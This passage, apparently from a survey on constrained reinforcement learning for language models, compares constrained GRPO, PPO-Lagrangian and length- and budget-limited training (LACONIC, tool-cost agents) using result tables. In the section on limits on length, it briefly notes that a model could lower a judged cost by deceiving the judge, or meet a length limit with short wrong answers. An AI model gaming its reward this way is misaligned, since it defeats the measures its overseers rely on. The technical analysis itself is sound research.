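| GRPO, zero reward after a violation | 89.7% | 80.0% | 94.7% | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| GRPO, hand-chosen fixed weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 97.1% | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Constrained GRPO, combining first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 98.7% | 0.868 | 0.743 |
| Constrained GRPO, standardising first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 0.796 | 0.774 |
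| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.721 | 0.737 |

Learned multipliers gave the best overall scores, but neither version of constrained GRPO met all three limits. With separate standardisation, 7.2% of plans left the drivable area, about seven times the permitted share. The test scenes are harder than ordinary ones, so the model may have come closer to meeting the limits during training.

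Standardising first kept 4.1 percentage points more plans in the drivable area than combining first did, but its progress was 0.072 lower. Part of its higher overall score therefore comes from being at a more cautious point on the trade-off curve.

In another test, models had to solve school mathematics problems in as few tokens as possible, with correctness as one of the constraints. Four methods gave these results for the largest model, which had 7 billion parameters.

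| Method | Average length in tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained GRPO, combining first | 120 | 73.1% |
| GDPO, a related method for several rewards | 127 | 76.8% |
| Constrained GRPO, standardising first | 257 | 88.7% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 328 | 89.1% |

The four points form a concave curve. Accuracy falls by 0.4 percentage points when answers shorten from 328 to 257 tokens, and by 11.9 points when they shorten from 257 to 127. The points come from different algorithms, so the true frontier could be higher and have a different shape. A method can also fall far below the frontier. In the same comparison with smaller models of 3 billion parameters, PPO-Lagrangian used 753 tokens and got 64.2% right, while constrained GRPO used 350 and got 80.2%.

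*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applies constrained GRPO to agents that make clinical decisions. The program blocks inadmissible actions before the multipliers weight the remaining costs.

### Limits on length

The tokens in an answer are easy to count, so a model can't lower its measured cost by deceiving a judge, but it can still meet the limit by giving short, wrong answers.

In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models with a limit $B$ on the average number of tokens per answer. They first tried the standard cost, $L/B - 1$ for an answer of $L$ tokens, but answers became extremely short because any positive multiplier on this cost rewards shortening even answers that are already within the limit.

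GRPO's standardisation probably makes this worse. If every answer in a group is correct, their rewards differ only because of length. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the multiplier, so even a tiny $\lambda$ pushes towards shorter answers as strongly as a large one.

LACONIC trains the model with the cost $\max(0, L/B - 1)$, where $L$ is the answer's length and $B$ is the limit. This cost is zero for every answer within the limit, but LACONIC updates the multiplier using the average length. It also caps the multiplier at $B/(L_{\max}-B)$, where $L_{\max}$ is the longest permitted answer, which keeps a long correct answer from scoring below a short wrong one. With a limit of 2,000 and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 1.

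The accompanying theorem bounds the accuracy lost by ignoring lengths below the limit. The bound is $B/L_{\max} = 0.5$ for these settings, or 50 percentage points, so the experiments are much more informative than the bound. The table shows results for DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, before and after training with a limit of 2,000. Average length is in brackets.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
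|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.8% (8,140) | 34.8% (3,976) |
| MATH | 85.9% (3,019) | 85.6% (1,556) |
| Minerva | 27.6% (4,134) | 31.8% (1,869) |
| OlympiadBench | 51.9% (5,410) | 49.0% (2,448) |
| Average | 51.1% (5,176) | 50.3% (2,462) |

Answers became 52% shorter, while average accuracy fell by 0.8 points. That average includes a 4.1-point gain on Minerva. Accuracy on the other three benchmarks fell by an average of 2.4 points, with the largest loss on the competition problems in AIME.

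Test answers averaged more than 2,000 tokens, but the limit applied to the training questions, where answers stopped at about 4,000 tokens, while test answers could run to 32,000. Someone who sets a limit to control running costs would need to check that answers stay within it on the questions users ask.

Another method, with a fixed penalty on length, reached 47.2% with 3,277 tokens. LACONIC was more accurate with fewer tokens, so at least 3.1 more points of accuracy were achievable at that length. Ordinary GRPO, with no length cost, reached 48.4% with 3,484 tokens, so it was also below the frontier.

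Liu and colleagues also trained a second model with a limit of 1,500. Its average response length fell from 9,940 to 2,914 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 46.7% to 44.6%. Both models lost about 0.3 percentage points of accuracy per 1,000 tokens removed. These are averages over wide ranges, so accuracy could still fall much faster at short lengths, as it did in the school mathematics results.

### Limits on tool use

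Each call an agent makes to a search engine, database or other model costs money. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives zero reward to any run that exceeds its spending limit, however good the answer. The paper describes direct training on this objective as impractical, because the agent can write almost anything in a tool request and the available tools keep changing. Its method instead uses a learned model of the tools to guide the agent's choices.

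The driving results support part of this concern. Giving zero reward after any violation lowered the overall score relative to the original model, while learned multipliers raised it. A plan that breaks one rule gets the same zero reward as a plan that breaks three, so the reward doesn't reflect which is closer to acceptable.

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains one agent for many budgets. The agent's input includes its remaining budget, and each starting budget $b$ has its own multiplier $\lambda_b$. The multiplier rises when $p_b$, the share of runs with budget $b$ that exceed it, is above the permitted share $\delta$, and falls when $p_b$ is below $\delta$. If training settles with $\lambda_b$ positive and below its cap, then $p_b = \delta$.

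Separate multipliers for different limits suit a reward–cost frontier whose slope changes with the limit. When the limit is small, one more tool call may determine whether the agent can answer, while at a large limit it may add almost nothing. A single multiplier would be too weak in the first case or too strong in the second. Like Canary's constraint, this constraint restricts how often runs exceed the limit but not by how much.
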